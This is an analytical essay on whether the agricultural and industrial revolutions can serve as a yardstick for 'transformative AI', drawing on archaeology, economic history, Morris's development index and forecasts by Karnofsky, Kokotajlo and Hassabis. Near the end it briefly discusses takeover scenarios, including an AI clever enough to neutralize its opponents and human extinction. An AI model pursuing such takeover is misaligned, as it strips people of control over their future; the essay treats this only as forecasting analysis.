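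The archaeobotanist Dorian Fuller and his colleagues found a much slower pace in actual plant remains. In 2009, they reported that at Tianluoshan, in eastern China, the share of rice that kept its grain when ripe rose from 27% to 39% between 6,900 and 6,600 years ago. At that pace, the change would have taken another 1,500 years to complete. In 2014, they compared more crops and sites and found that most traits of domesticated crops took centuries to millennia to develop, at similar rates in different parts of the world. Early farmers may have slowed the process by harvesting before the grain was ripe or by mixing in seed from wild plants.

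People began cultivating crops before the crops were fully domesticated, and they kept gathering wild food afterward. At Tianluoshan, rice rose from 8% to only 24% of all plant remains over 300 years. People combined farming and gathering for most of the 3,000 to 5,000 years that Scheidel gives for the change to full farming.

States came later still. *Against the Grain* (2017), by the political scientist James Scott, dates the first small, walled, tax-collecting states in Mesopotamia to about 3100 BCE, more than 4,000 years after people there had domesticated crops and settled down. Scott thinks these states needed grain because it ripens all at once, above ground, where a tax collector can measure it and carry it off. But the long gap shows that grain alone was not enough. Scott says that even four hundred years ago, much of the world's population may never have met a tax collector.

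In Hanson's fitted curves, the switch to farming is the sharper of the two transitions, but the curves track only total world growth. Archaeological evidence shows that much had changed before that growth sped up.

### How farmers replaced foragers in Europe and Japan

Farming spread across Europe at about 1 km a year, or 25 km in a generation. Fort, Pareta and Sørensen (2018), in *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion*, explain why it could not have spread much faster. If farmers spread by moving, their frontier can advance no farther in a generation than the longest distance people move in that time. Records of how far people in small farming societies move put that limit at about 3 km a year on land.

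Farming spread through Europe mostly because farmers themselves moved, which can be slower than the spread of ideas. Fort and colleagues cite DNA evidence that early farmers in Germany, Hungary and Spain had more than 90% of their ancestry from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey. For Scandinavia, they plotted the dates of the earliest cereals at 63 sites against distance from Oxie, in southern Sweden, and found that farming advanced only 0.44 to 0.66 km a year. Their model attributes less than half that speed to foragers who married into farming communities or took up farming, except under very extreme assumptions.

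An average speed doesn't show what happened when farmers reached a place where foragers already lived. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, modeled that encounter by adapting equations that ecologists use for competing species. In simpler symbols than theirs, the model is

change in H per year = a·H·(1 − H/M) − b·H·F

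change in F per year = c·F·(1 − F/N) + e·b·H·F − d·H·F

H is the number of foragers and F the number of farmers. Without contact between the groups, foragers grow at rate a and farmers at rate c, which includes migrants from elsewhere. Growth slows as each population nears the most people the land can support, M for foragers and N for farmers. H·F represents contact, which removes foragers at rate b and farmers at rate d. The foragers removed may die, leave or become farmers, and e sets how many become farmers.

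Depending on the rates in this model, the farmers may replace the foragers, the foragers may outlast the farmers, or both groups may survive. With some rates, the result depends on how many people each group starts with. For the real cases, Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues considered only settings in which farmers survived in the long run, because the archaeological record usually shows that outcome.

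They labeled each radiocarbon date as belonging to foragers or farmers, then fitted the model to the dates from eastern Iberia (69 dates), Denmark (102) and the Japanese island of Kyushu (58). They ran the model with many combinations of rates and kept those that best reproduced the changing number of dates for each group. The model matched all three records closely. In each region, the best fits began with roughly one farmer for every seven foragers. The table gives average times, with 95% ranges in parentheses.

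| Region | Years until farmers outnumbered foragers | Years until foragers disappeared | Runs in which foragers disappeared by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 175 (137–213) | 341 (262–424) | 97.8% |
| Kyushu | 417 (315–513) | 523 (389–651) | 100% |
| Denmark | 458 (387–527) | 735 (669–795) | 44.6% |

The takeover in Iberia, where farmers came mainly by sea, took about seven generations. In Denmark, foragers were still present at the end of more than half of the simulation runs. The average of 735 years presumably covers only the runs in which foragers vanished, so it probably understates how long they lasted.

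The Danish figures also leave out the longest delay, because the model's timeline starts only 100 years before the earliest farming date in each region. Farmers had reached the area just south of Denmark by about 5200 BCE, but their frontier then did not move for over a millennium. Foragers and farmers had extensive contact during that time, especially after about 4400 BCE, so the foragers must have known about farming for centuries. After about 4000 BCE, farming spread as far as central Sweden.

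Climate may explain the wait. Fort and colleagues cite evidence that Scandinavia warmed rapidly around 4000 BCE, which gave crops a longer growing season. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues held climate constant, so they couldn't test this explanation. Their results show that population growth, migration and contact could have produced the observed curves, but they don't rule out other causes. Most of the estimated rates also have wide ranges, as expected with so few dates.

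### Places that gave up farming

Farming often failed or retreated. As it spread from Kyushu to the rest of Japan, some communities returned to hunting and gathering during the first millennium BCE. On Spain's Valencian coast, the earliest traces of farming may come from settlers who failed, though archaeologists can't yet tell whether later farmers descended from them.

Britain is a more striking example. In 2012, Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller compared radiocarbon dates for cereal grains and hazelnut shells. They argued that people in much of Britain took up cereals, then largely abandoned them for well over a thousand years in favor of livestock and wild foods. Cereal growing returned on a large scale only in the Bronze Age. If they are right, someone who judged the agricultural revolution by Britain in 3000 BCE could have concluded that it was temporary.

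Industrial societies have had depressions and wars, but none has gone back to hand production for a thousand years. The closest equivalent to such a reversal occurred in countries that had not yet industrialized. By Paul Bairoch's estimates, India's share of world manufacturing fell from about a quarter in 1750 to under 2% in 1900, partly because British factory cloth displaced cloth made by Indian spinners and weavers.

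### Revised estimates of British growth

In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley concluded that early estimates of British growth during the industrial revolution were too high. Economic historians had thought that output took off within a generation, and estimates that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published in 1962 implied rapid growth after 1800. *Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution* (Antràs and Voth, 2000) summarizes Crafts and Harley's reasons. Deane and Cole had used an unsuitable price index to correct for inflation, and an older index of industrial output had given far too much weight to cotton.

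Cotton's weight matters because cotton grew much faster than other industries. Suppose its output rises twentyfold while the output of every other industry doubles. Total industrial output then roughly triples if cotton counts for 6% of industry at the start, and more than quadruples if it counts for 12%.

The table also shows total factor productivity, the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contributions of extra labor, capital and land. The last row comes from *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020), which uses newer data and starts in 1770.

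| Estimate | Output growth per year, to 1800 | Output growth per year, 1800 to about 1830 | Productivity growth per year, to 1800 | Productivity growth per year, 1800 to about 1830 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein, from the older output data | 1.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Crafts and Harley, 1992 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.35% |
| Crafts, 2020 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.32% | 0.38% |

Over thirty years, annual growth of 2.7% more than doubles output, while 1.6% raises it by about 60%. Britain's workforce was growing by 1.3% a year at the time, so output per worker barely rose.

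Antràs and Voth checked these results against records of wages, profits and rents. These payments should rise with productivity, because an economy that gets more out of the same labor, capital and land can pay more for them. Antràs and Voth found almost no productivity growth between 1770 and 1800 and some acceleration afterward.

Critics have challenged the revision. R. V. Jackson gave fast-growing industries more weight and found that industrial growth sped up as early as the 1780s. Javier Cuenca Esteban argued from customs records that Crafts and Harley had underestimated cotton. Peter Temin pointed out that Britain exported many kinds of manufactured goods, whereas a country that had improved only at making cotton and iron should have imported most of the others. Crafts and Harley answered with a more flexible model of trade in which slow, concentrated progress could produce the same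 exports. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected to relying on national totals at all, because these miss changes such as regional specialization and the growing use of women's and children's labor.

Later research places some of the change earlier. According to City AM's *Industrial Revolution*, a report on a University of Cambridge study of occupations, the share of working men who produced goods rose from 28% to 42% between 1600 and 1700. If so much of the workforce was already in industry by the mid-eighteenth century, later growth in industrial output came less from new workers and more from higher output per worker. In a 2014 paper, Crafts accepted that industrial productivity had therefore grown faster than he and others believed in the 1980s, though still more slowly than earlier writers had claimed. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the rise in output growth during the Industrial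 Revolution to the shrinking role of land in production. The details remain unsettled, but none of this work supports a return to the older view that growth took off suddenly.

### The long wait for steam

Famous inventions had little effect on the whole economy at first because so few people worked with them. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of British workers. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) cites an estimate that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower if James Watt had never improved the steam engine. Early engines burned too much coal, and water power stayed cheaper for many users for decades.

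| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in British output per worker |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 points a year |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

Steam's effect on productivity peaked 80 to 100 years after Watt patented his engine in 1769. Electricity's main effect on US productivity came in the 1920s, about 40 years after Thomas Edison began to supply power in New York. Computing was faster. By the estimates Crafts uses, computers and communications equipment added 0.61 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. But a technology's contribution to growth over a few decades is a poor guide to the size of the transition it belongs to, since few people would say that computing had changed the world more by 1990 than the Industrial Revolution had.

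### When wages rose and people noticed

In 2009, the economic historian Robert Allen argued that British workers waited decades for their share of the gains from industrialization. He called this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who had accused industrialists of growing rich on their workers' misery. In a widely quoted version of the figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) follows Allen in placing the turning point for wages around the middle of the nineteenth century.

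Crafts agrees that wages lagged but finds a much smaller gap. He uses Allen's method to calculate that output per worker rose by 39%, not 46%. Allen's own wage index rose by 18%; the 12% comes from a different index. The table sets all values for 1770 at 100.

| Year | Output per worker | Wages, adjusted for the cost of living | Wages, adjusted for the price of British output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 |
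| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 |

The two wage columns adjust the same pay for different prices. Adjusting for the cost of living shows what workers could buy, while adjusting for the price of British output shows what share of their output they received as pay. The columns differ because factories made goods such as cotton cloth much cheaper, and Britain exported a lot of them. Using the second measure, Crafts finds that labor's share of national income rose from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44.4%. The share going to profits also rose, mostly at the expense of landowners.

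Crafts is more convincing on labor's share, because he could use price data that Allen didn't have. But Allen's basic observation still holds, since workers' purchasing power rose less than output per worker in the seventy years to 1840, by 27% compared with 44%. Rapid population growth probably held wages down. Crafts estimates that in earlier times the same population increase would have cut real wages by about a quarter, and Bouscasse and colleagues also attribute the stagnation to population growth.

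An average gain of 12% over fifty years is too slow for anyone to feel, but the change was obvious to people in particular trades. Handloom weavers did well when spinning machines made yarn cheap, and their numbers grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. They then lost work to power looms. Their average weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, and by 1850 only 43,000 were left.

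As late as 1819, David Ricardo, a leading economist, told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later, he added a chapter to his main book conceding that machinery could make workers worse off. Engels had used the term "industrial revolution" by 1845, but it became common in English only in the 1880s, after Arnold Toynbee's lectures on the subject.

Nobody living through the agricultural revolution could have seen it as a trend. At Tianluoshan, the share of rice that kept its grain when ripe rose by about one percentage point per thirty-year generation. A forager in Iberia would have noticed at once when new neighbors cleared the forest for fields, but could not have known that the same thing was happening across the continent.

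### How other countries industrialized

Industry spread mainly through the movement of knowledge and equipment, not whole populations. Britain tried to prevent this by banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843, but artisans and machines still reached other countries. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 and helped build a spinning mill in Rhode Island.

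Countries that industrialized later often grew faster because they could adopt machines that others had spent decades improving. In 1991, the World Bank estimated that output per person took 58 years to double in Britain from 1780, 47 years in the United States from 1839, 34 years in Japan from the 1880s and 11 years in South Korea from 1966. The British estimate now looks too short, since output per worker rose by only 58% between 1780 and 1860 in Crafts's newer estimates, which makes the contrast with South Korea even greater.

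Britain, the first country to industrialize, also lost its lead. Economics Observatory reports that British trend growth peaked at 1.25% a year in the mid-nineteenth century and that US growth overtook it after 1870. Britain's growth alone would have suggested that the Industrial Revolution was fading just as it was transforming other countries.

### Crafts's new method of invention

*Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was "the invention of a new method of invention", not rapid early growth. Earlier societies had also made important inventions, but progress usually slowed once people had worked out the obvious uses. In Britain, inventors increasingly tested what worked, recorded it and built on one another's results, so technological progress continued past the point where earlier bursts would have died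 out.

British patents granted between 1702 and 1841 provide some evidence that the breakthroughs came first and a much larger number of smaller improvements followed. Half of the top 0.5% of patents had appeared by 1794, but half of all patents from the period came after 1823.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) write in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that an invention such as the light bulb raises the level of productivity once, while technologies that keep prompting further inventions affect growth for longer.

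In Crafts's estimates, British productivity growth doubled from 0.32% a year before 1800 to 0.64% between 1830 and 1860. The extra 0.32 percentage points a year would make an economy only 10% more productive after 30 years than it would otherwise have been, but 61% more after 150.

Crafts's account explains how a revolution could be so large yet so slow to appear in the figures. It is harder to test than a claim about output, because nobody can measure a method of invention directly, and patent counts also depend on the law and the cost of applying. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, acknowledges that economists still disagree about why technological progress sped up.

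On this view, how much work AI does matters less than whether it makes research more productive. A chatbot that saves every office worker an hour a day would be closer to the light bulb. AI that permanently sped up discovery in medicine, materials and engineering would resemble what Crafts thinks happened in Britain, even if output hardly changed for the first twenty years.

### Size, speed or both

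A benchmark can measure the size of a transition, by comparing the world before and after it, or its speed, by tracking how much changes in a year or a generation.

The early Industrial Revolution was slow by modern standards. British output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830. At 2% a year, an ordinary rate for a rich country, output per worker rises by almost half in twenty years. Britain took more than seventy years after 1770 to achieve the same increase. Ordinary growth would therefore meet a benchmark based only on speed. If the benchmark considered only size, AI could take 5,000 years to meet it, as farming did, which is too long to matter to anyone planning for AI now. A benchmark that combined speed and size might require a change as large as industrialization within the roughly two centuries that industrialization has taken.

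Disagreements about AI often concern speed more than size. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI's economic and social effects will take decades. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower adoption of those products by people and organizations. Hospitals, for example, need evidence that a system is safe, and companies may have to reorganize their work before it saves them money. They don't expect the effects to be small, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

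MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress about a century of technological progress into roughly a decade once it can do the work of human researchers. They estimate that AI's potential research effort has been growing more than twentyfold a year because of more computing power and better algorithms, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Even if that growth slowed considerably, they argue, AI would soon contribute more research than people do. They acknowledge that the need for physical experiments could slow progress, but still expect it to accelerate overall.

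The two forecasts are partly about different things, since discoveries could come ten times as fast while courts, schools and hospitals took decades to use them. But they also differ on how far AI would depend on existing organizations. Faster research might have produced an efficient steam engine decades earlier, but it would have done much less to hurry the owners of thousands of workshops into building new factories. AI could avoid some of that delay if it could set up and run new businesses itself, because those businesses would have no old habits to change.

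Physical work could still be a bottleneck. Kishtainy notes that machines would have to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers before they could take over the whole economy. But he thinks AI, like computing, may raise productivity sooner than steam or electricity did. Crafts expected this too, and in the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021) he cites better science, more spending on research and the ability of machine-learning systems to improve over time.

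Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, regards AI as an emerging general-purpose technology, like electricity or the digital computer. Such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but very gradually and at different times in different places. If AI eventually replaces human labor in most domains, however, he thinks the agricultural and industrial revolutions would be the closest analogues.

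Garfinkel bases that comparison on how profound the change would be, not how sudden. If AI took fifty years to replace most human labor, the change would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale of decades and still be faster than either revolution.

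## Whether one scale can cover both revolutions

Both revolutions made world output grow about ten times faster, if Davidson's rough figures for early history are right. Their effects on most other measures differed greatly in size, and they probably moved well-being in opposite directions.

| Measure | Agricultural revolution | Industrial Revolution | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of world output | From 0.03% to 0.3% a year | From 0.1% to 1% a year, later 3% | Match at tenfold, but the early data are very weak |
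| Number of people | About 200-fold by 1750 | About ninefold since 1750 | Differ in size: farming's is larger |
| Population growth rate | Little lasting change from about 0.04% a year | Peak of just over 2% a year | Differ in size: industry's is larger |
| Energy per person | 1.6-fold in 5,000 years, 6.4-fold by 1700 | 6.1-fold from 1800 to 2000 | Match only if the whole farming era counts |
| Well-being | Probably somewhat worse on average | Life expectancy up by about 36 years | Probably differ in sign |
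| Way of life | Foragers became farmers in villages | Farmers became wage earners in towns | No unit for comparing size |

The match in output growth also depends on the dates chosen. It disappears if the industrial figure extends into the twentieth century, when output grew thirty times as fast as before 1700.

### A single measure, by ratio or by difference

The simplest solution is to choose one measure and accept what it misses, but that choice also determines which revolution counts as bigger. Farming changed the world far more than industry has so far when measured by population growth, but it may have lowered life expectancy. A forecaster who picks a measure because it suits AI may therefore rank the two revolutions without noticing.

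Comparing ratios instead of absolute differences makes the two revolutions look more alike in energy use. For population, it changes which one looks larger, because the industrial revolution has added more people than the agricultural revolution did but multiplied the population by a smaller factor.

Ratios are also meaningful only for quantities with a true zero, so we can say that life expectancy doubled but not that a way of life did. And equal ratios on different measures needn't be equally important. Few people would consider the rise in life expectancy in the industrial era, by a factor of about 2.2, a smaller achievement than the sixfold rise in energy use.

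### Morris's social development index

Morris combined several measures into an index of social development so that he could compare the West with the East over 16,000 years and explain why the West came to dominate. He did not build it to compare the two revolutions. He defines social development as a society's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment and get things done. He stresses that a higher score doesn't make people worthier or happier, so he deliberately leaves well-being out of the index.

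The index has four traits: energy capture, organization, war-making capacity and information technology. Morris uses the size of the largest city as a stand-in for organization. For information technology, he combines the share of people who can read and use numbers with a multiplier for the tools they have. On each trait, the region with the highest level in 2000 gets 250 points, and every other score is proportional to that:

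points = 250 × (a society's level ÷ the highest level in 2000)

Americans captured 230,000 kcal per person per day in 2000, so each point for energy represents 920 kcal. The table gives his scores for the West.

| Year | Energy capture | Organization | War-making | Information technology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 5.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.45 |
| 5000 BCE | 8.72 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 8.76 |
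| 1700 | 34.87 | 5.62 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 40.98 |
| 1800 | 41.41 | 8.43 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50.63 |
| 1900 | 100.25 | 61.80 | 5.00 | 3.19 | 170.24 |
| 2000 | 250.00 | 156.37 | 250.00 | 250.00 | 906.37 |

On a chart 10 cm high, the line would rise by less than half a millimeter over the first 5,000 years of farming and by more than 9 cm over the two centuries after 1800.

Early change looks tiny because Morris scores everything against levels in the year 2000. War-making capacity and information technology, which together carry half of the available points, rose several hundredfold after 1800, so their earlier scores are minute. Societies without writing or number symbols get zero for information technology by definition, because Morris knows of no way to compare how well they stored and shared knowledge. That is a fair reason, but as a result the beginning of farming appears on the index almost entirely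 as a rise in energy capture.

Equal weights in 2000 also produce unequal weights in other periods. Energy makes up 82% of the Western score in 1800 but 28% in 2000. Morris gives the four traits the same maximum because he sees no good reason to favor one. He adds that even if there were a reason to favor one today, nobody could assume that the same weights had been right for 16,000 years, but that doubt applies to equal weights too.

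The choice of reference year makes a large difference. With 2000 as the reference year, the total rises by a factor of 7.5 from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and by a factor of 18 from 1800 to 2000. If each trait instead got 250 points for its Western level in 1800, the same estimates would give factors of about 20 and 350.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the four levels together and takes the fourth root, would give the same ratios with any reference year. But it would be zero whenever any trait was zero. Morris awards no points for writing before about 3300 BCE, so every earlier society would score zero.

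Morris acknowledges that an ordinary chart misleadingly suggests almost no change before 1800. On a logarithmic axis, he sees a long rise that gradually speeds up. He therefore regards the period since 1800 as an extreme case of growth that had gone on for thousands of years, not as a complete break. But changing the axis doesn't determine how to weight the traits.

The index also leaves open whether to compare differences or ratios, and the choice determines whether Morris's forecast is a bigger change than the Industrial Revolution. He expected a score of at least 5,000 points by 2100. That would add over 4,000 points to the Western score for 2000, nearly five times what the West gained from 1800 to 2000. But the score would rise by a factor of only 5.5, compared with 18 in the industrial era.

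Adding a measure of well-being would bring other problems. The United Nations' Human Development Index, one of the models for Morris's index, combines life expectancy, education and income. Its highest possible score is 1.0, so it could hardly record a future in which every country far surpassed today's best conditions.

### Ranking events without measuring them

Historical changes can be ranked by size without a common unit. On this approach, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are the two largest changes in history, and AI qualifies as comparable if its effects exceed those of every change that happened between them.

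In his book *On the Edge*, the writer Nate Silver rates inventions on a scale from 1 to 10, which thezvi discusses in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. An 8 is a candidate for technology of the century, such as electricity or the car. The 9s are the most important inventions of all time, including fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press. A 10 begins a new epoch, as AI would if it took over humanity's dominant position on Earth. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* places a 10 above both agriculture and the Industrial Revolution.

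Each step up on Silver's scale, as on the earthquake scale he borrows from, is ten times as powerful and happens about a tenth as often. Seismologists have instruments that measure how strongly the ground moves, but Silver has no equivalent for inventions, so only the frequency part of his scale has a clear meaning. "Technology of the century" is a rank, and nothing in the scale shows that agriculture was ten times as powerful as electricity.

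People can still compare inventions in pairs. When Silver rated blockchain a 7, thezvi ran a poll comparing it with various inventions rated 6, and blockchain lost badly. Such polls reveal obvious mistakes, but they record only what the respondents believe. Silver's scale also gives agriculture the same rating as the printing press, which Karnofsky did not include among his examples.

A ranking of events doesn't show how much larger one was than another. By Muehlhauser's estimates, world life expectancy varied by perhaps 5 years between 1000 BCE and industrialization. If AI added 6 years, that gain would rank above every change in that period but would be only a sixth of the gain from industrialization.

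The claim that each revolution brought a larger change than anything between them is also doubtful for the agricultural revolution. In Morris's Western series, energy use per person rose far more between 5000 BCE and 100 CE than in the first 5,000 years of farming. So if the agricultural revolution means the beginning of farming, a larger change in energy use came between the two revolutions. Defining it as the whole farming era avoids this problem but leaves no period between the revolutions to compare them with.

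Which revolution ranks higher can also depend on the quality being compared. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) distinguish how many areas of life a change affects, how basic those areas are, and how large the change is over a short period. They suggest that the agricultural revolution was perhaps the most basic change in history and the industrial revolution probably the most extreme. They rate both revolutions very high on all three qualities. The third rating seems too high for the agricultural revolution, which took thousands of years.

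### What the word "or" allows

Karnofsky's definition requires a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". A transition comparable to either revolution would therefore qualify, and the words in parentheses only make clear that a more significant one would too.

That "or" can have two meanings. Someone "taller than Tom or Jim" is normally taller than both, so "more significant than the agricultural or industrial revolution" could mean more significant than each. But "comparable to" one or the other suggests that matching either is enough, and a comparable transition satisfies the definition. On a literal reading, then, AI has to match only the smaller revolution, and which one is smaller depends on the measure.

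| Measure | Smaller revolution | What AI would have to match |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of world output | About equal | Tenfold faster growth, or about 30% a year |
| Number of people | Industrial | A ninefold rise, to about 75 billion |
| Population growth rate | Agricultural | Almost no lasting change |
| Energy per person | Agricultural, if it means early farming | A 1.6-fold rise |
| Well-being | Agricultural | Possibly a small decline |
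| Way of life | Unclear | A lasting change in how most people live |

This sets the threshold far too low for some measures. Energy per person in the West rose 2.5-fold in the twentieth century, so the age of cars and power grids would count as transformative. If people can also choose whichever measure suits them, a slight fall in average well-being would be enough.

Karnofsky almost certainly didn't intend this. He seems to have assumed that the revolutions were about the same size, in which case his "or" would make no difference.

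Replacing "or" with "and" doesn't help much. AI would then have to multiply the population 200-fold to meet the population measure. To match both revolutions on well-being, it might have to both lower and raise it.

### Five imagined outcomes

The choice of measure matters for AI only if it changes which futures count as transformative. The table below tests this on five imagined outcomes, using a demanding version of each benchmark: tenfold faster growth, a ninefold change in population, a sixfold change in energy per person, a change in well-being, for better or worse, as large as that of the industrial revolution, and a lasting change in how most people live.

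| Outcome | Output growth | Population | Energy per person | Well-being | Way of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 30% a year, daily life little changed | Yes | No | Yes, after about 11 years | No | No |
| Permanent surveillance state, ordinary growth | No | No | No | Only on political freedom | Yes |
| Most jobs automated, growth of 4% | No | No | No | Depends on who gets the income | Yes |
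| Billions of AI workers, stable human population | Depends on how fast their number grows | Only if they count as people | Probably not | Depends on who benefits | Depends on whether people still work |
| Human extinction | Probably not | Yes, as a fall | No value | Yes, as a total loss | Yes |

Fast growth might change daily life little if most of the extra output went into more factories, robots and data centers. This outcome easily meets Cotra's criterion but does poorly on Karnofsky's original question of how many people a change affects and how deeply. It probably couldn't last, since whoever controlled so much production could change other people's lives at will. The result for energy assumes that the energy needed per unit of output again falls to about a third of its starting level, as it has since 1820.

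Karnofsky writes that whether a leap in surveillance would count as transformative depends on its consequences. If one government used AI surveillance to rule the world permanently, the share of people living in democracies would fall to zero, but life expectancy and income might not change.

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo describes several ways control could shift before economic growth speeds up. In one, an AI system costs $10,000 per hour of thought, which is too expensive to transform the economy, but it is clever enough to neutralize its opponents. He is concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He argues that this could easily come years before world output speeds up, or years after.

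He finds a precedent in European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but on the chart he uses, world output was still roughly on its old path. A commenter on the essay's forum version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, replied that world population growth had already doubled by 1700, from 0.09% to 0.18% a year. That weakens the claim that faster growth came later, but the rise was far too small to show how much power had changed hands.

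If AI automated jobs but growth was only 4%, the outcome would meet Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages. Growth could stay this low if regulation kept AI out of large parts of the economy. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* describes the view that governments will stop AI from innovating in fields such as housing and medicine. Growth of 4% would fail Cotra's test by a wide margin, but it would just pass the looser test of adding as many percentage points to growth as the Industrial Revolution had by the years after 1850, which requires 3.9%.

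If AI workers counted as people, it would take about 66 billion of them to raise the world's population ninefold. If each used 115 watts, as a moderately active adult does, they would raise world energy use by about 40%. Energy use per human would then rise 1.4-fold, less than the 1.6-fold rise of early farming. Counting the AI workers as people would meet the population benchmark, but energy use per head would then fall by more than 80%. To increase output by 30% a year on their own, the AI workers would have to double in number, or in output per worker, every two to three years.

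If humans went extinct, life expectancy and energy per person would be undefined, because both are averages across a population. World output would fall to zero unless AI systems kept an economy going, in which case it might grow faster than before. A growth benchmark could therefore count extinction as either a collapse or a success.

Way of life is the only measure that clearly covers the surveillance state, automated jobs and extinction, but it is also the only one without a unit. Output growth is the easiest to forecast and check, but only one of the five outcomes is clearly transformative by that measure.

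### Hassabis's "ten times bigger" and "ten times faster"

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, often compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. By September 2024, The Press and Journal had quoted him as saying that AI would be "at least as big as the Industrial Revolution, possibly bigger". In an interview with the Guardian in the summer of 2025, he went further and said he expected change "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster", as Crouse (2025) reports in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*.

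Hassabis has since repeated the comparison. Business Today's *Deepmind CEO* (2026) reports a version he gave at a summit in India in February 2026, and The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes another from a podcast. In a conversation at Stanford, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he spoke of ten times the impact, over a decade instead of a century. He said this amounted to "a hundred X" and was probably an underestimate, whereas in 2025 he had qualified the comparison with "maybe".

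The attribution is therefore accurate, but Hassabis doesn't name a measure in any of these quotations. The table shows what "ten times bigger" would require on several measures. One column multiplies the amount added during the industrial era by ten, and the other multiplies the factor of change by ten.

| Measure | Industrial change | Ten times the added amount | Ten times the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
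| World output growth | 0.1% to 1% a year | 12% a year | 300% a year |
| World population | Ninefold since 1750 | About 80 billion people | About 750 billion people |
| Energy per person in the leading region | 38,000 to 230,000 kcal a day | About 2.2 million kcal | About 14 million kcal |
| Life expectancy | About 30 to 66 years | About 430 years | About 1,600 years |
| Morris's index for the West | 51 to 906 points | About 9,500 points | About 162,000 points |

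Interpretations based on output growth range from a very strong boom to an economy that quadruples every year. Another uses total output, which has risen more than a hundredfold over the past two centuries. A thousandfold rise in one decade would mean doubling every year.

On some measures, a change ten times as large is impossible. For example, too few people remain in extreme poverty for AI to repeat the industrial era's reduction even once. Way of life has no unit, so "ten times the change" is meaningless for it.

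"Ten times faster" is easier to interpret, because Hassabis gives the two periods. His "hundred X" also follows if ten times as much change happens in a tenth of the time. But a century covers little more than British industrialization, and most of the worldwide gains took about two centuries. A fair comparison has to measure the size and speed of the change over the same period.

At Stanford, Hassabis said he was "a little bit astounded" that economists doubt the effects of AI and ask where those effects are in GDP. Their question is reasonable if his claim concerns output, but much less so if it concerns science or medicine, where he expects many of the benefits. He used the comparison mainly to urge economists and others to start planning for an enormous change, though, and it hardly matters for that purpose whether the factor is three or thirty.

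### Whether the comparison should stay vague

Karnofsky similarly wanted to ask of any cause, "What's the highest imaginable impact here?" Most causes fall so far below the two revolutions that a funder can rule them out without choosing a measure. He also wanted the term to include many kinds of AI, partly because the risks might differ between them. The five imagined outcomes support using a broad term, since any single number would exclude an outcome he would probably want to consider.

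A rough scale can also show what people disagree about. thezvi argues that most people who expect advanced AI to turn out fine really expect it to have about as much impact as the internet. If they said so, the debate could turn to how large the effects will be, and Silver's scale is precise enough for that.

A precise definition can do harm if it measures the wrong quantity. Kokotajlo describes people who reasoned that a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 implied nearly a 50% chance of 8% world growth by 2025. World growth has stayed near 3%. By that reasoning, forecasters should now think transformative AI by 2032 much less likely, even if AI could become dangerous before it affects growth. Kokotajlo would rather work hard to make a good definition precise than use a poor one that is already precise.

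But that argument only counts against bad measures. Suppose two forecasters both give transformative AI a 50% chance by 2040. If one means 30% growth and the other means AI that can do most jobs, we learn almost nothing from their agreement, and in 2040 they could look at the same world and disagree about who was right. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone consider the existing definitions too broad for forecasting, and they note that some writers already call current AI transformative. Morris's modest case for numbers applies here too. He doesn't think they make his account more objective than a description in words, but to use them he has to say what he is measuring and why, so critics can see exactly where they disagree.

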